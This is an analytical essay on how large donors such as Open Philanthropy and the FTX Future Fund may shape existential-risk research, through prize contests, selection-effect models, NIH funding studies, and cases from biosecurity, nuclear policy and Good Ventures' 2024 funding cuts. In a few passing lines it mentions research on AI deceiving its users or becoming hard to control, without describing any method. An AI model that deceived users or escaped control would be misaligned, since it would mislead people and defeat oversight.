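| Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | FTX Future Fund's regranting programme | A named panel, mostly from effective altruist organisations | 341 | $120,000 |
| Future Fund worldview prize, 2022 | FTX Future Fund | The fund, with outside forecasters as a check | Cut short | Probably nothing |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Good Ventures | Anonymous Open Philanthropy employees | 135 | $225,000 |

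*Announcing a contest* (Vaintrob, Moorhouse and Monrad, 2022) named 13 judges for the criticism contest, including the three organisers. Four worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism or sat on its board, and another was Open Philanthropy's chief of staff. No judge had a veto, and judges could recuse themselves over conflicts of interest.

The largest award, $25,000, went to Alex Bates for two pieces on how GiveWell and others handle uncertainty. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a critique of an Open Philanthropy report that forecast the arrival of advanced AI by comparing computers with brains and evolution. Lukas Gloor also won $20,000, for a new approach to population ethics. The judges gave $1,000 to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which attacked the assumptions behind the contest. The organisers did not award a further $100,000 they had offered for work likely to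 cause a major change of course.

The Future Fund's own prize was much more ambitious. *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead et al., 2022) published the fund's working estimates and offered money to anyone who could change them. Nick Beckstead, who supplied the figures, put the chance of catastrophe from losing control of AI at 15%, assuming that AI able to do nearly any human job arrived by 2070. An entry that moved this estimate to 7% or 35% would win $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would win $1.5 million.

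Under these thresholds, a sceptic needed much weaker evidence than a pessimist to win the largest prize. Moving from 15% to 3% means cutting the odds by a factor of about 5.7, while moving from 15% to 75% means multiplying them by 17. But FTX went bankrupt seven weeks after the announcement, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid.

Open Philanthropy's contest asked how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI) was by 2043, and how likely a catastrophe was if AGI came by 2070. Open Philanthropy (2023) disclosed that its judges' own answers to the second question ranged from about 5% to about 50%, a wide range for people said to share a worldview. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, lists two first prizes of $50,000. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow won one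 for arguing from interest rates that financial markets do not expect AGI within 30 years. Quintin Pope won the other for disputing an argument from human evolution that AI could suddenly become both far more capable and hard to control. The other four winners also leaned towards scepticism, and one of them put the chance of a particular kind of AI deception arising by default below 1%.

### Whether the winners changed any grants

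The clearest effect was in global health. Critics won a $1,000 honourable mention for arguing that GiveWell had overlooked how the benefits of deworming children fade over time. GiveWell accepted that including this would lower its estimate, and calculated that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants.

Existential-risk funding has no equally clear example. When readers asked what Open Philanthropy had learned, Schukraft replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He added that a search for the best challenges would naturally produce winners more sceptical than the judges. His announcement does not mention any grant that changed because of an entry. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety then doubled between 2024 and 2025, but rapid progress in AI could explain that even if no one ignored the sceptics.

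Gavin Leech, a judge who read 170 entries to the criticism contest, thought people were looking for its effects too soon. In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, he argued that fundamental criticism changes people over about three years, by which time they have forgotten its source. His claim fits many people's experience of changing their minds, but nobody could use it to check whether the contest worked.

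The best evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for serious disagreement comes from its grants rather than its prizes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which skilled forecasters gave far lower odds of extinction from AI than specialists did. That December, Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the institute for further research. They totalled $6.3 million over three years, 28 times the whole prize fund of the AI Worldviews Contest. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview and awarded the institute another $75,000.

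Even Bates, who won $25,000 in each of the two completed contests, about as much as a critic could hope to win, could not have planned a career around prizes. Vaintrob and colleagues did offer to look for advance funding for larger projects, though they might deduct it from any prize.

### Who sets the terms

The rules of a contest also determine which criticism can win. Beckstead said in his announcement that the Future Fund might be right about AI's importance but working on the wrong parts of the problem. A reader pointed out that none of the prizes covered this, and Beckstead answered that the fund had started with something it could judge fairly cleanly. Cremer and Kemp's criticism would have had the same problem, because they mostly disputed the field's values and methods, and the prizes were for changing probabilities.

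The criticism contest was broader, but its organisers cautioned entrants against questioning a specific individual's motives. That is normally sensible, but it is awkward when a movement depends on a few individuals' money. One entrant, using the name Sven Rone, did write about Bankman-Fried, whose fortune was paying for the prizes. *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried* (Carmichael, 2023) recounts Rone's warning in September 2022 that relying on Bankman-Fried created conflicts of interest and that attacks on his image could damage effective altruism. The entry won nothing, though one judge recommended it to readers after the results came out. Most entries won nothing, so this isn't evidence that the judges were protecting a donor, but it does show that a contest does little to guarantee that a correct warning will get attention.

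Defenders reply that somebody has to judge quality. A funder who paid every critic regardless of merit would waste money, and a researcher who keeps making bad arguments is not entitled to a grant for being unorthodox. This is true, but a funder who strongly disagrees with a conclusion will find it hard to judge the argument on its merits, and someone other than the funder can judge it instead.

Beckstead and colleagues at the Future Fund wrote that entrants to its prize contest could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. They therefore arranged for an outside company to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the entrant would get at least $200,000. The fund collapsed before it could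 award any prizes, and Open Philanthropy had its employees judge its own contest.

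## How funding can bias a field without corrupting any researcher

One view is that a donor can shift a field's opinions without changing any researcher's mind. If the donor funds people who already hold an opinion, they can publish more and train more students than their rivals, so the opinion will spread even if the donor never interferes with their work. This is called a selection effect, because the change comes from which researchers get funding. Critics and defenders of large donors mostly argue about whether money changes what researchers think.

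The philosophers Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner argued in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), a paper on the drug industry, that a sponsor can bias a field of entirely honest people if the researchers start out with different views, the field rewards those who produce the most, and the sponsor can choose whom to fund. They began with a case from cardiology.

### The heart drugs

In the late 1970s the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that doctors might prevent cardiac arrest by suppressing the irregular heartbeats that often come before it. He was cautious because the available drugs sometimes made the heartbeat worse, and he thought the vast majority of patients with irregular beats needed no treatment. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether those patients survived.

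Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more hopeful about the drugs and judged them by whether they stopped the irregular beats. Doctors call this a surrogate endpoint, an easily measured outcome that stands in for the one they care about, in this case survival. Testing whether a drug suppressed the beats took days or weeks, while testing its effect on survival took years and cost far more.

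Drug companies naturally went to Morganroth and Winkle. They also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Through the early 1980s the companies kept paying for trials of beat suppression, and beat suppression gradually became the normal measure even among researchers without industry money. Industry-funded researchers published a great deal and went on to write textbooks and sit on FDA panels.

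Holman and Bruner point out that in 1986, after years of industry support, Morganroth recommended the same methods as he had in 1978. Companies paid him because he already held those views, so he could honestly say that their money was not the reason he held them.

The choice of measure was worth a lot of money. Holman (2015), in *The Fundamental Antagonism*, calculates that Lown's restrictions would have removed nearly 85% of manufacturers' intended patients. The choice of measure could also hide deaths. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial of one such drug, lorcainide, in which nine of 48 patients on the drug died within six weeks, against one of 47 on a placebo. The trial's investigators concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic, and added that they had not designed the study to measure survival.

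A government-organised trial that began in 1987 finally measured it. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) gives the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on a placebo (3.0%). The drugs had suppressed the irregular beats as intended. Rough estimates of the American death toll over the 1980s range from 240,000 to 700,000. The trial covered only people who had already had a heart attack, and *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) argues that doctors later applied its result too broadly.

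The case is imperfect evidence for a pure selection effect. In Holman's fuller account, which Leefmann summarises, Morganroth used his position as chair to block critical discussion, and companies published the same studies several times and sometimes hindered contrary ones. The companies also cancelled Winkle's contracts when he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. That changed who had money, but it also penalised him for reaching an unwelcome conclusion, and other researchers may have noticed.

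Reviews of clinical trials give broader support. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, note that industry-sponsored trials are more likely to favour the sponsor, yet score as well as independent trials on the usual quality checks, and sometimes better. Fraud and sloppy work would not produce that pattern. Selection by funders could explain it, but so could an honest-looking choice of a weak comparison drug or a decision not to publish.

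### The model

Because the history involves both selection and pressure, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which pressure is impossible. They adapted it from the philosopher Kevin Zollman's model of scientific communities.

Twenty researchers choose between two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but the researchers don't know this. (In the heart-drug case, A would be giving no drug.) They also measure success differently, as Lown and Morganroth did, so each treatment has a different success rate for each researcher, drawn from a bell curve centred on the true rate. B might succeed 43% of the time by one researcher's measure and 52% by another's.

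Each round then goes as follows:

1. Each researcher tries whichever treatment they think is better. At the start, the number of trials they can run varies between 50 and 100.
2. They share the results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.
3. There is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. The newcomer who takes the place starts with random beliefs and learns a method from someone already in the field. The more trials a researcher runs, the more likely the newcomer is to learn from them.

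A sponsor who sells treatment B then funds every researcher whose method overstates B's success rate by more than 3 percentage points, putting it above 48%. The funding only pays for extra trials. Researchers change their beliefs about the treatments only in response to data, and they never switch methods.

Suppose 20 researchers each run 75 trials a round, and five of them use methods the sponsor likes. Without a sponsor, those five run 375 of the 1,500 trials, so they train 25% of newcomers. If the sponsor gives each of them 100 extra trials, they run 875 of 2,000 and train about 44%. The newcomers they train learn the methods the sponsor likes, so the sponsor funds them as well. Once nine of the 20 researchers use these methods, they train about 66% of newcomers.

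Holman and Bruner's training rule is a version of the Moran process, which biologists use to model evolution in small populations. In its simplest form, with only two methods, if the five sponsored researchers are *r* times as productive as the other 15, the chance that their method eventually takes over the whole field is (1 − *r*⁻⁵) / (1 − *r*⁻²⁰). Without a sponsor, all 20 are equally productive and the chance is 5/20, or 25%. With 20 extra trials for each sponsored researcher, *r* is 95/75 and the chance rises to about 70%. With 100 extra, it is about 99%. The takeover could be slow, since with a 2% chance that someone leaves each round, it takes 1,000 rounds on average for 20 people to leave.

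A method can come to dominate a field without leading it to the wrong answer. For example, the sponsor would fund a researcher whose method scores B at 49% and A at 50%, but that researcher still ranks the two correctly. The field reaches the wrong answer when enough methods score B above A.

### More money, more diversity and a second funder

In the full simulations, the more the sponsor spent, the less often the field settled on the better treatment. Even small amounts of funding made a noticeable difference.

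Diversity of method also made the field easier to steer. If everyone measured success in the same way, the sponsor would have nobody to pick out. Suppose the methods' scores for B have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. Only about 2% of researchers then score B above 48%, and most groups of 20 include none of them. With a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, about 31% do, or about six in a group of 20.

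This complicates Cremer and Kemp's call for researchers from more disciplines and moral traditions to study extinction. If one funder still decided whom to support, it would have more kinds of researcher to choose from. But Holman and Bruner's model leaves out any benefit of diversity. The average method is correct by construction, so any departure from it is an error, and no researcher ever has an insight that the others lack. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto, whose own model gives a similar result, conclude that a sponsor can exploit diversity, not that diversity is bad for science.

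Holman and Bruner also added a public funder, modelled on the US National Science Foundation, that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials a round. This made matters worse. Researchers' own output starts out spread evenly between 50 and 100 trials, so half of those without a sponsor would qualify. The sponsor in this version paid for 20 extra trials, so 90% of sponsored researchers would qualify, because they needed just over 55 trials of their own. The public funder therefore ended up rewarding the same people a second time. When it counted only the trials researchers ran without sponsorship, the field reached the truth much more often.

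The same thing could easily happen in AI safety. A new donor looking for people with strong track records will probably find many whose past work Coefficient Giving funded. Because the field depends so heavily on one funder, discounting that work could mean ignoring much of what the best-known applicants have done. The donor could still ask what each applicant had achieved per dollar, which would partly correct for the head start that earlier funding gave some of them.

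All these results are probably exaggerated, because the researchers in the model treat each other's data as if everyone measured success in the same way. Real scientists argue about methods, and cardiologists argued for years about how to measure whether the heart drugs worked. Those arguments did not stop the field from adopting the wrong measure, though they may be part of why somebody eventually ran the right trial.

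### A sponsor that has to learn whom to fund

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto raised a different objection: the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model knows each researcher's success rates in advance. Nobody has that information, not even the researchers, and they suspected that this assumption produced the result.

The objection may be a little too strong, because a company can see that one cardiologist counts heartbeats and another counts deaths without knowing anyone's success rate. It was still worth testing, and the model built to do so has 100 scientists investigating a hypothesis that is true but bad for the sponsor. On average, a scientist's study has a 55% chance of confirming the hypothesis, with some scientists higher and some lower. The sponsor starts out knowing nothing about the scientists. It keeps a score for each one, which rises when a study it funded helps the sponsor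 and falls when one doesn't. Half the time it uses these scores to decide whom to fund next, and half the time it chooses at random so that it can keep learning about scientists it might have misjudged.

The sponsor learned quickly enough that, over 400 rounds, it often prevented the scientists from agreeing on the truth. When their methods varied a lot, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. Nobody trains newcomers in this model, and the bias comes entirely from whose studies take place. A scientist without a grant produces no results that round, and the others update only on the results they see.

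They then added a second funder, which chose scientists at random. With only the random funder, every scientist believed the true hypothesis by the end of each 400-round run they plotted. With both funders, the field usually reached the true hypothesis too, though more slowly and not in every run, and the sponsor needed a more varied group of scientists to mislead it. They concluded that awarding grants at random, even with only part of the money, might counteract selection better than awarding them for merit.

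This result is suggestive, but the simulation did not include a merit-based funder for comparison. The random funder could pay for as many scientists as the sponsor could, so the improvement may have come from a large second budget with no agenda rather than from the randomness. The paper also says that anyone considering random funding should first model its drawbacks, and that most actual grant lotteries draw only from proposals that have passed a quality check.

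### From a drug company to a philanthropist

In these models, a sponsor can bias a field just by consistently preferring some researchers over others, so the case against Moskovitz and Tuna's funding doesn't depend on their having a drug to sell, as a pharmaceutical company does. A donor who thinks AI could cause extinction may sincerely judge work by researchers who share that view to be more useful, better argued and more urgent.

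Several features of existential-risk funding would help such a preference take effect. Coefficient's staff seek out most grantees themselves, and the organisation has hired programme officers partly because they think like the people who approve their grants. Donors also pay for fellowships and training, so they influence who enters the field as well as how much each person produces.

The effect may be larger in existential-risk research than in Holman and Bruner's model. An unsponsored researcher in the model still runs 50 to 100 trials a round, much as a cardiologist without drug-company money still has a hospital job. Someone who cannot get a grant to study human extinction may have to take other work. If the 15 unsponsored researchers in the earlier example had to stop, the five sponsored ones would train all the newcomers.

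The sponsor in the model never funds anyone it disagrees with, whereas Open Philanthropy did pay for some research that challenged its views. If the sponsor also gave 100 extra trials to five of the other researchers, the favoured five would train 35% of newcomers instead of 44%. Funding dissenters therefore reduces the bias considerably, but the share returns to 25% only if the sponsor funds them in proportion to their numbers.

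Selection can also work through the choice of subject, even when everyone's methods are sound. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) gives the example of Wilhelm Hueper, who correctly showed that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry supported his research because it gave the industry another cause of lung cancer to point to. Funding can have a similar effect even if nobody intends to distract. If donors pay for excellent research on AI and engineered pandemics but very little on how wars and climate change might combine, readers will see plenty of good evidence about AI and pandemics and may conclude that the combination of war and climate change is a minor worry.

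### When the world is slow to answer

Doctors could find out that they were wrong about encainide and flecainide because a trial could count deaths. Once investigators did so, the argument was over within about two years, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial. No trial can show how likely AI is to end civilisation. Researchers can test parts of the problem, such as whether a particular system deceives its users, but the overall estimate still depends heavily on judgement.

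*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, by the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018), models a field with weak evidence and two schools of thought, one closer to the truth. Established scientists decide which younger ones get permanent posts, and they slightly favour their own school. Akerlof and Michaillat add that the model could equally describe grants, because grant recipients often go on to review applications.

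Suppose that, on merit alone, candidates from the better school would succeed 50% of the time and those from the worse school 40%. Now suppose reviewers accept candidates from their own school 20% more often than merit warrants, and candidates from the other school 20% less often. Reviewers from the better school then accept 60% of their own school's candidates and 32% of the other's, while reviewers from the worse school accept 48% of their own school's and 40% of the other's. If only a tenth of reviewers belong to the better school, its candidates succeed 42% of the time and the worse school's about 46%. The worse school grows faster and eventually takes over, although its members are no more biased than anyone else.

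In this example, the better school wins only if it starts with more than about 22% of the scientists. Weaker evidence raises this threshold. If merit alone gave success rates of 50% and 48%, the threshold would be about 45%. Without any bias, the better school always wins, however weak the evidence, though it may take a long time.

Akerlof and Michaillat's reviewers change as the field changes, but a single dominant donor stays in place when opinion shifts. If the only reviewer permanently belongs to the worse school, 48% of that school's candidates succeed each year, compared with 40% of the better school's, and the worse school wins no matter how many people started on the other side. If the donor belongs to the better school, the same bias speeds the field towards the truth. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the donor was right to begin with or is willing to change sides.

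A philanthropist may differ most from a drug company in being willing to change sides. A company profits from a treatment whether or not it works. When the FDA proposed to approve flecainide only for the sicker patients, the drug's maker, 3M, complained in an internal memo that this would be "most detrimental to our market success", and persuaded the agency to widen the approval. Someone who gives money away to prevent extinction gains nothing from being wrong about what might cause it (unless, as Kevin Bass alleges of Moskovitz, they also own shares in the companies concerned). Such a donor has good reason to fund the closest equivalent to the trial that exposed the heart drugs. But a donor can sincerely want the truth without being able to tell which researchers are right, and will then probably still prefer the ones who sound right.

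In all of these models, the modellers also know the right answer because they set it themselves. Holman and Bruner could call their simulated field biased because they had set the success rate of treatment A at 50% and of B at 45%. Nobody has a known answer like this against which to check existential-risk research. If a field comes to agree with its main donor, the cause may be selection, or the donor may have recognised good arguments early and the rest of the field caught up. Part of the disagreement, including much of Cremer and Kemp's criticism, is about values, which can't be measured by a success rate.

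Weatherall and colleagues say that modelling alone cannot show that something did happen, so they rest their case about tobacco propaganda on their own, related model together with the historical record. For existential-risk research, the models show that honest testimony does little to settle whether funding has biased the field. Researchers who say that no donor ever told them what to think may be right, and Morganroth could truthfully have said the same.

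A grantmaker could test for selection more directly by comparing the opinions that successful and unsuccessful applicants had published before they applied. If the two groups had similar views about the risks, selection at that stage would be weak. If their views differed widely, selection might be the reason, but so might the quality of the proposals. The comparison would miss people who never applied. Most of Coefficient's grantees did not start by applying, so it would also need to include people its staff considered but never contacted.

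## Whether money moves researchers from one topic to another

Holman and Bruner's simulated researchers never change their methods, however much money a sponsor offers. Real researchers can, and many people suspect that scientists switch topics when a foundation announces an interest in some danger. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from American health research, which has far more money and far better records than the study of human extinction.

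### The price of a small change of subject

The US National Institutes of Health lets scientists propose almost anything within its broad mission. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for topics its staff have chosen. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied 453 of these requests from 2006 to 2009, typically worth $2 million to $3 million, to find out which scientists responded.

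That required a measure of how far each call lay from each scientist's earlier papers. Myers used an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine runs on biomedical texts. It scores the similarity of two documents, *a* and *b*, by adding up a contribution from every topic *j*:

Sim(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = *λ*(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *f*(*j*) is how common topic *j* is across all documents, and *λ*(*j*, *x*) is larger the more often document *x* mentions it. Two documents score highly if they both often mention the same rare topic. The two square roots multiply to 1/*f*(*j*), so a shared topic that appears in 1 in 10,000 documents adds 100 times as much to the score as one that appears in 1 in 100, if the two documents mention both topics equally often.

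*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that scientists mostly applied to funding calls very close to their existing work. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Larger sums also attracted more applicants, but they mattered much less than similarity.

In the published paper's online appendix, Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in expected grant funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, a very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in the same species. A DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, again tested in rhesus monkeys, is one standard deviation further away and about average for an NIH applicant's next project. Most outsiders would call the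 dengue and HIV-relative projects the same job, yet on Myers's estimate the virologist would want four times the money to take the latter.

(A larger-sounding version of this result comes from an earlier draft. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reprints that draft's abstract, which gives the cost as an extra $1 million a year. In the published abstract Myers wrote only of "a substantial amount of funding".)

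Changing topics is hard partly because single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000, and partly because researchers' knowledge, interests and collaborators are tied to their current work. A philosopher or policy analyst who moves from nuclear war to AI has no equipment to replace, so the fourfold figure may well be too high for much of existential-risk research.

The estimate may also be too high for health science in general. NIH staff told Myers that they used these calls partly to fill gaps in their portfolio, and those gaps probably exist because scientists found the topics unattractive. Pressure from Congress could instead make the estimate too low, because that pressure tends to favour diseases with good scientific opportunities.

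I think the largest difference, though, is what happens to someone who refuses.

A health scientist who ignores a targeted call can still send her own idea to the NIH, often in the same year. Myers therefore measured how much money it took to get researchers to change topics when they had another way to seek funding. Where one donor supplies most of the money, a researcher who declines to follow that donor's interests may have nowhere else to apply, and might change topics for much less money.

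### Newcomers and converts

Scientists in Myers's data resisted new topics because of the work they had already done. Doctoral students have done very little, so they have much less reason to resist. Myers did not measure this, but it suggests that a donor can change a field more cheaply by paying for new people than by persuading established ones. Suppose a field has 100 researchers who will never change topic, and a donor adds 25 posts a year on a new topic. After four years, half the field works on the donor's topic, though nobody has switched. This is the same selection effect as before, applied to topics instead of methods.

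Established scientists sometimes move, but often for reasons other than money. Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) followed the subfields of 452 life scientists who had died prematurely. After the deaths, articles by people who had not collaborated with the dead scientist rose by 8.6% on average. Many of these people were new to the subfield, and their articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. They entered after a powerful figure had died, although no funder had issued a call for their work.

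COVID-19 was a much larger test, with scientists producing more than 95,000 papers and preprints on it in 2020 alone. Kellogg Insight's *How Has Covid-19 Shaped Scientists—and the Future of Science?* reports that the people most likely to switch to the subject were well advanced in their careers and already highly productive, which is evidence against the idea that only newcomers change a field. But grants had little to do with it. COVID-19 papers were substantially less likely than others to cite a funding source, and the grants they did cite tended to support researchers who had moved only a short way from their previous work. Scientists will apparently move to a distant topic in response to an emergency they can see, but a donor worried about a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't count on that.

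Among 36 million papers from 1970 to 2020, those further from a scientist's earlier topics also tended to have less impact. Myers found, however, that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, possibly enough to make up for the grants' extra cost. The two findings are consistent if the productive scientists who applied had not moved far from their earlier topics.

Anyone who measures a donor's influence from a grants database is also likely to overestimate it. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023), a comparison of European Union and NIH programmes, found that large funding programmes clearly changed the projects they paid for but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications. Applicants may use the funder's vocabulary to describe work they were going to do anyway. Research can also produce results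 outside the area the funder intended. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), summarise research finding that half of the patents that came from additional NIH spending were for a different disease from the intended one.

### Money arrives in biosecurity

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, argued in 2019 that Open Philanthropy was pulling her field towards the wrong risks. She described biosecurity as covering everything from natural outbreaks to laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks, with global catastrophes among the least likely events. Open Philanthropy's money, she argued, was "absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity" and turning the field's attention to those catastrophes. She thought the resulting change in thinking and policies might be irreversible and had outpaced academic scrutiny.

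She already held this view of the odds before the dispute. In 2014 she had argued that synthetic biology is hard, that amateurs are not very good at it, and that even experts struggle to make a pathogen more dangerous. She also thought terrorists had little interest in biological weapons of mass destruction. In 2017 she criticised Bill Gates for talking about bioterrorists, arguing that this drew attention away from states.

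People sympathetic to Open Philanthropy replied that an unlikely event can still deserve most of the attention. To use invented numbers, if a natural pandemic that kills 10 million people has a 1-in-50 chance of happening each year, the expected toll is 200,000 deaths a year. An engineered pandemic that kills four billion people has the same expected toll if its annual chance is 1 in 20,000. But if Lentzos is right about how difficult such an attack would be, the chance might be more like 1 in two million, and the expected toll falls to 2,000. The two sides then disagree about a probability that nobody can measure, and each can be reasonable given its own estimate.

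An adviser to philanthropists raised other objections. Lentzos seemed to assume that money for catastrophic risks had to come at the expense of everything else, when Open Philanthropy could fund both. She also described her colleagues as highly capable people whom a rich foundation could easily sway, which doesn't sit well together. (It does if the foundation is the only one paying. Capable people need salaries too.)

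The most relevant reply came from someone who had talked to biosecurity researchers and become more convinced that one funder could redirect a field. The researchers were pleased to have a large new funder but wary of how suddenly the fundable topics had changed. Open Philanthropy had brought in new people and redirected some established researchers towards global catastrophes. This is one person's summary of private conversations, so it is weak evidence. It doesn't contradict Myers, however, because an expert on biological weapons who starts writing about engineered pandemics has made only a small change of topic, which is the kind that funding can bring about.

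Later grant figures are weaker evidence, both for and against Lentzos, than they first seem. Work on pandemics that could threaten civilisation received only about 4% of philanthropic spending on biosecurity in around 2024, so Open Philanthropy clearly didn't dominate the field as a whole. But most of that spending came from large health funders, whose money pays for much more than policy research. Lentzos was worried about the small group of specialists who think about deliberate and accidental misuse of biology. Open Philanthropy could have dominated funding for that group while providing very little of the total. A better test would apply Myers's similarity measure to what those specialists published before and after they received its grants.

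The pandemic that began months after Lentzos's article was not a deliberate attack. Experts still argue over whether it started with an infected animal or a laboratory accident, but either would belong to the more ordinary part of her spectrum. This supports her view of which disasters to expect first, but it is almost no evidence about the rarer ones. With the invented odds above, the chance of getting through seven years without an engineered catastrophe is 99.97% if Open Philanthropy's supporters are right and even closer to 100% if Lentzos is, so the absence of one since 2019 does not help decide between the two views.

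Many researchers began working on COVID-19 within months, mostly without waiting for a foundation to ask them. This also weakened the idea that a donor's emphasis had permanently fixed the field's attention.

### Money leaves nuclear policy

The MacArthur Foundation had funded research on nuclear weapons since the 1980s. In 2021 it announced that it would make a last round of grants and stop. Estimates of its share of private funding for nuclear policy in the years before it left range from about a third to a little over half, depending on the period and the kinds of work counted.

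In the mid-2010s the foundation made a large, time-limited commitment to reducing the world's stocks of material that can be used in weapons. An outside evaluation later found no convincing route from the grants to that goal, and the foundation moved its money. Its reasons had nothing to do with disliking what grantees concluded. By the standards of hits-based giving, the foundation behaved respectably, because it checked on its bet and acted on the result.

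Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, while MacArthur was winding down its nuclear grants, and demand for independent analysis of nuclear risk rose just as funding for it fell. The Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Ploughshares Fund still funded the field. Longview Philanthropy started a nuclear programme and hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's, to help lead it. None of the three was ready to replace MacArthur's grants in full.

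Governments kept employing nuclear experts throughout, so the knowledge did not vanish. But paid work became scarcer for people who wanted to study nuclear policy without working for a government that has one. This kind of pressure differs from the one Lentzos described and is probably stronger, because losing a salary disrupts a researcher's work more than turning down a grant on a subject she doesn't care about.

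### The areas Good Ventures dropped

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several sub-areas, which together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and that by default it would not enter new causes in the near term. It planned to keep increasing its giving in its main areas. The foundation wanted a more manageable number of strategies that its leaders believed in and had the time and energy to engage with.

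Good Ventures did not publish a list, so readers pieced one together from what grantees had heard. It included wild animal welfare, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Most of this isn't existential-risk research, but the same donors and advisers were involved, and the episode is an unusually clear example of how a decision by two people affects a researcher.

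Even a small share of a donor's grants, such as 5%, can be enormous for a field. Coefficient Giving made roughly $840 million in grants in 2025. Five per cent of that would have been $42 million, more than Jaan Tallinn's fund gave to AI safety that year.

Moskovitz explained himself at length in an online discussion. Oliver Habryka, head of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna were worried about their reputations, or about "weird" projects that might impose more burdens on them. Moskovitz first said this was basically right, then withdrew his agreement when people took him to mean only public relations. He said he was short of energy, attention and political influence rather than money, and found it draining to answer for grants he didn't believe in.

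He said he had thought about insect welfare for a long time and still wasn't convinced that it should take money from work on chickens, cows or pigs. He would rather someone who felt strongly about it took over. He included digital minds in the circle of moral concern, but thought that research on them encouraged people to imagine that AI is dangerous only if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He also said of the rationalist community around LessWrong, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it did good on balance.

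Habryka thought this description was too mild. He thought Good Ventures had ruled out particular methods, associations and conclusions more than it had narrowed its priorities. Lightcone had lost its funding even though it worked on AI safety, which was still a priority. People often studied digital minds because they thought it would help AI go well. Habryka objected to a donor deciding beforehand which answers to a complicated problem were acceptable.

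In a later podcast interview he went further, saying that since about 2023 or early 2024 even a good project had needed to pose an *obviously* low risk to the donors' reputation, not just a low one, because Open Philanthropy's staff did not have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. If so, the effect would reach well beyond the projects that Moskovitz disliked. A programme officer who is 90% sure that a grant would be acceptable, but can't ask, may well decide not to propose it.

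Habryka had lost money through the change and thought Open Philanthropy's grants as a whole did more harm than good, so he was not a neutral witness. The podcast's hosts invited Open Philanthropy to record an episode, but it sent a written response instead. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, had already answered part of the charge in the 2024 discussion. He agreed the decision belonged to Good Ventures and that his staff would be somewhat more constrained. Habryka said they would no longer be able to make a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but thought calling the shift "huge" was a matter of judgement.

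Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed less about how the policy worked than their tone suggests. Moskovitz said he had first tried to cut selectively, found that he couldn't predict which grants he would regret, and ended up making broad cuts. He also said that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. Habryka had complained about roughly this arrangement, in which the donor excludes whole categories because checking individual cases takes too much time. They differed mainly over the motive, which Habryka took to be fear of bad publicity and Moskovitz described as responsibility for what his money did, including giving a platform to people he loathed.

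The exit also changes what can be inferred from the fact that almost every grant Coefficient's leadership approves goes through. If staff know that a subject is closed, they stop proposing grants in it, and grants that nobody proposes can't lower the approval rate. The rate therefore doesn't measure the donors' influence where it is greatest.

Some other donors stepped in. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain the organisation's insect-welfare work until the end of 2026, but its other projects on those animals had no secure funding. The organisation raised some money for work on digital minds but received no long-term commitments. That subject eventually gained new funding in 2025, when Longview, Macroscopic Ventures and the Navigation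 Fund jointly offered grants for research on AI sentience.

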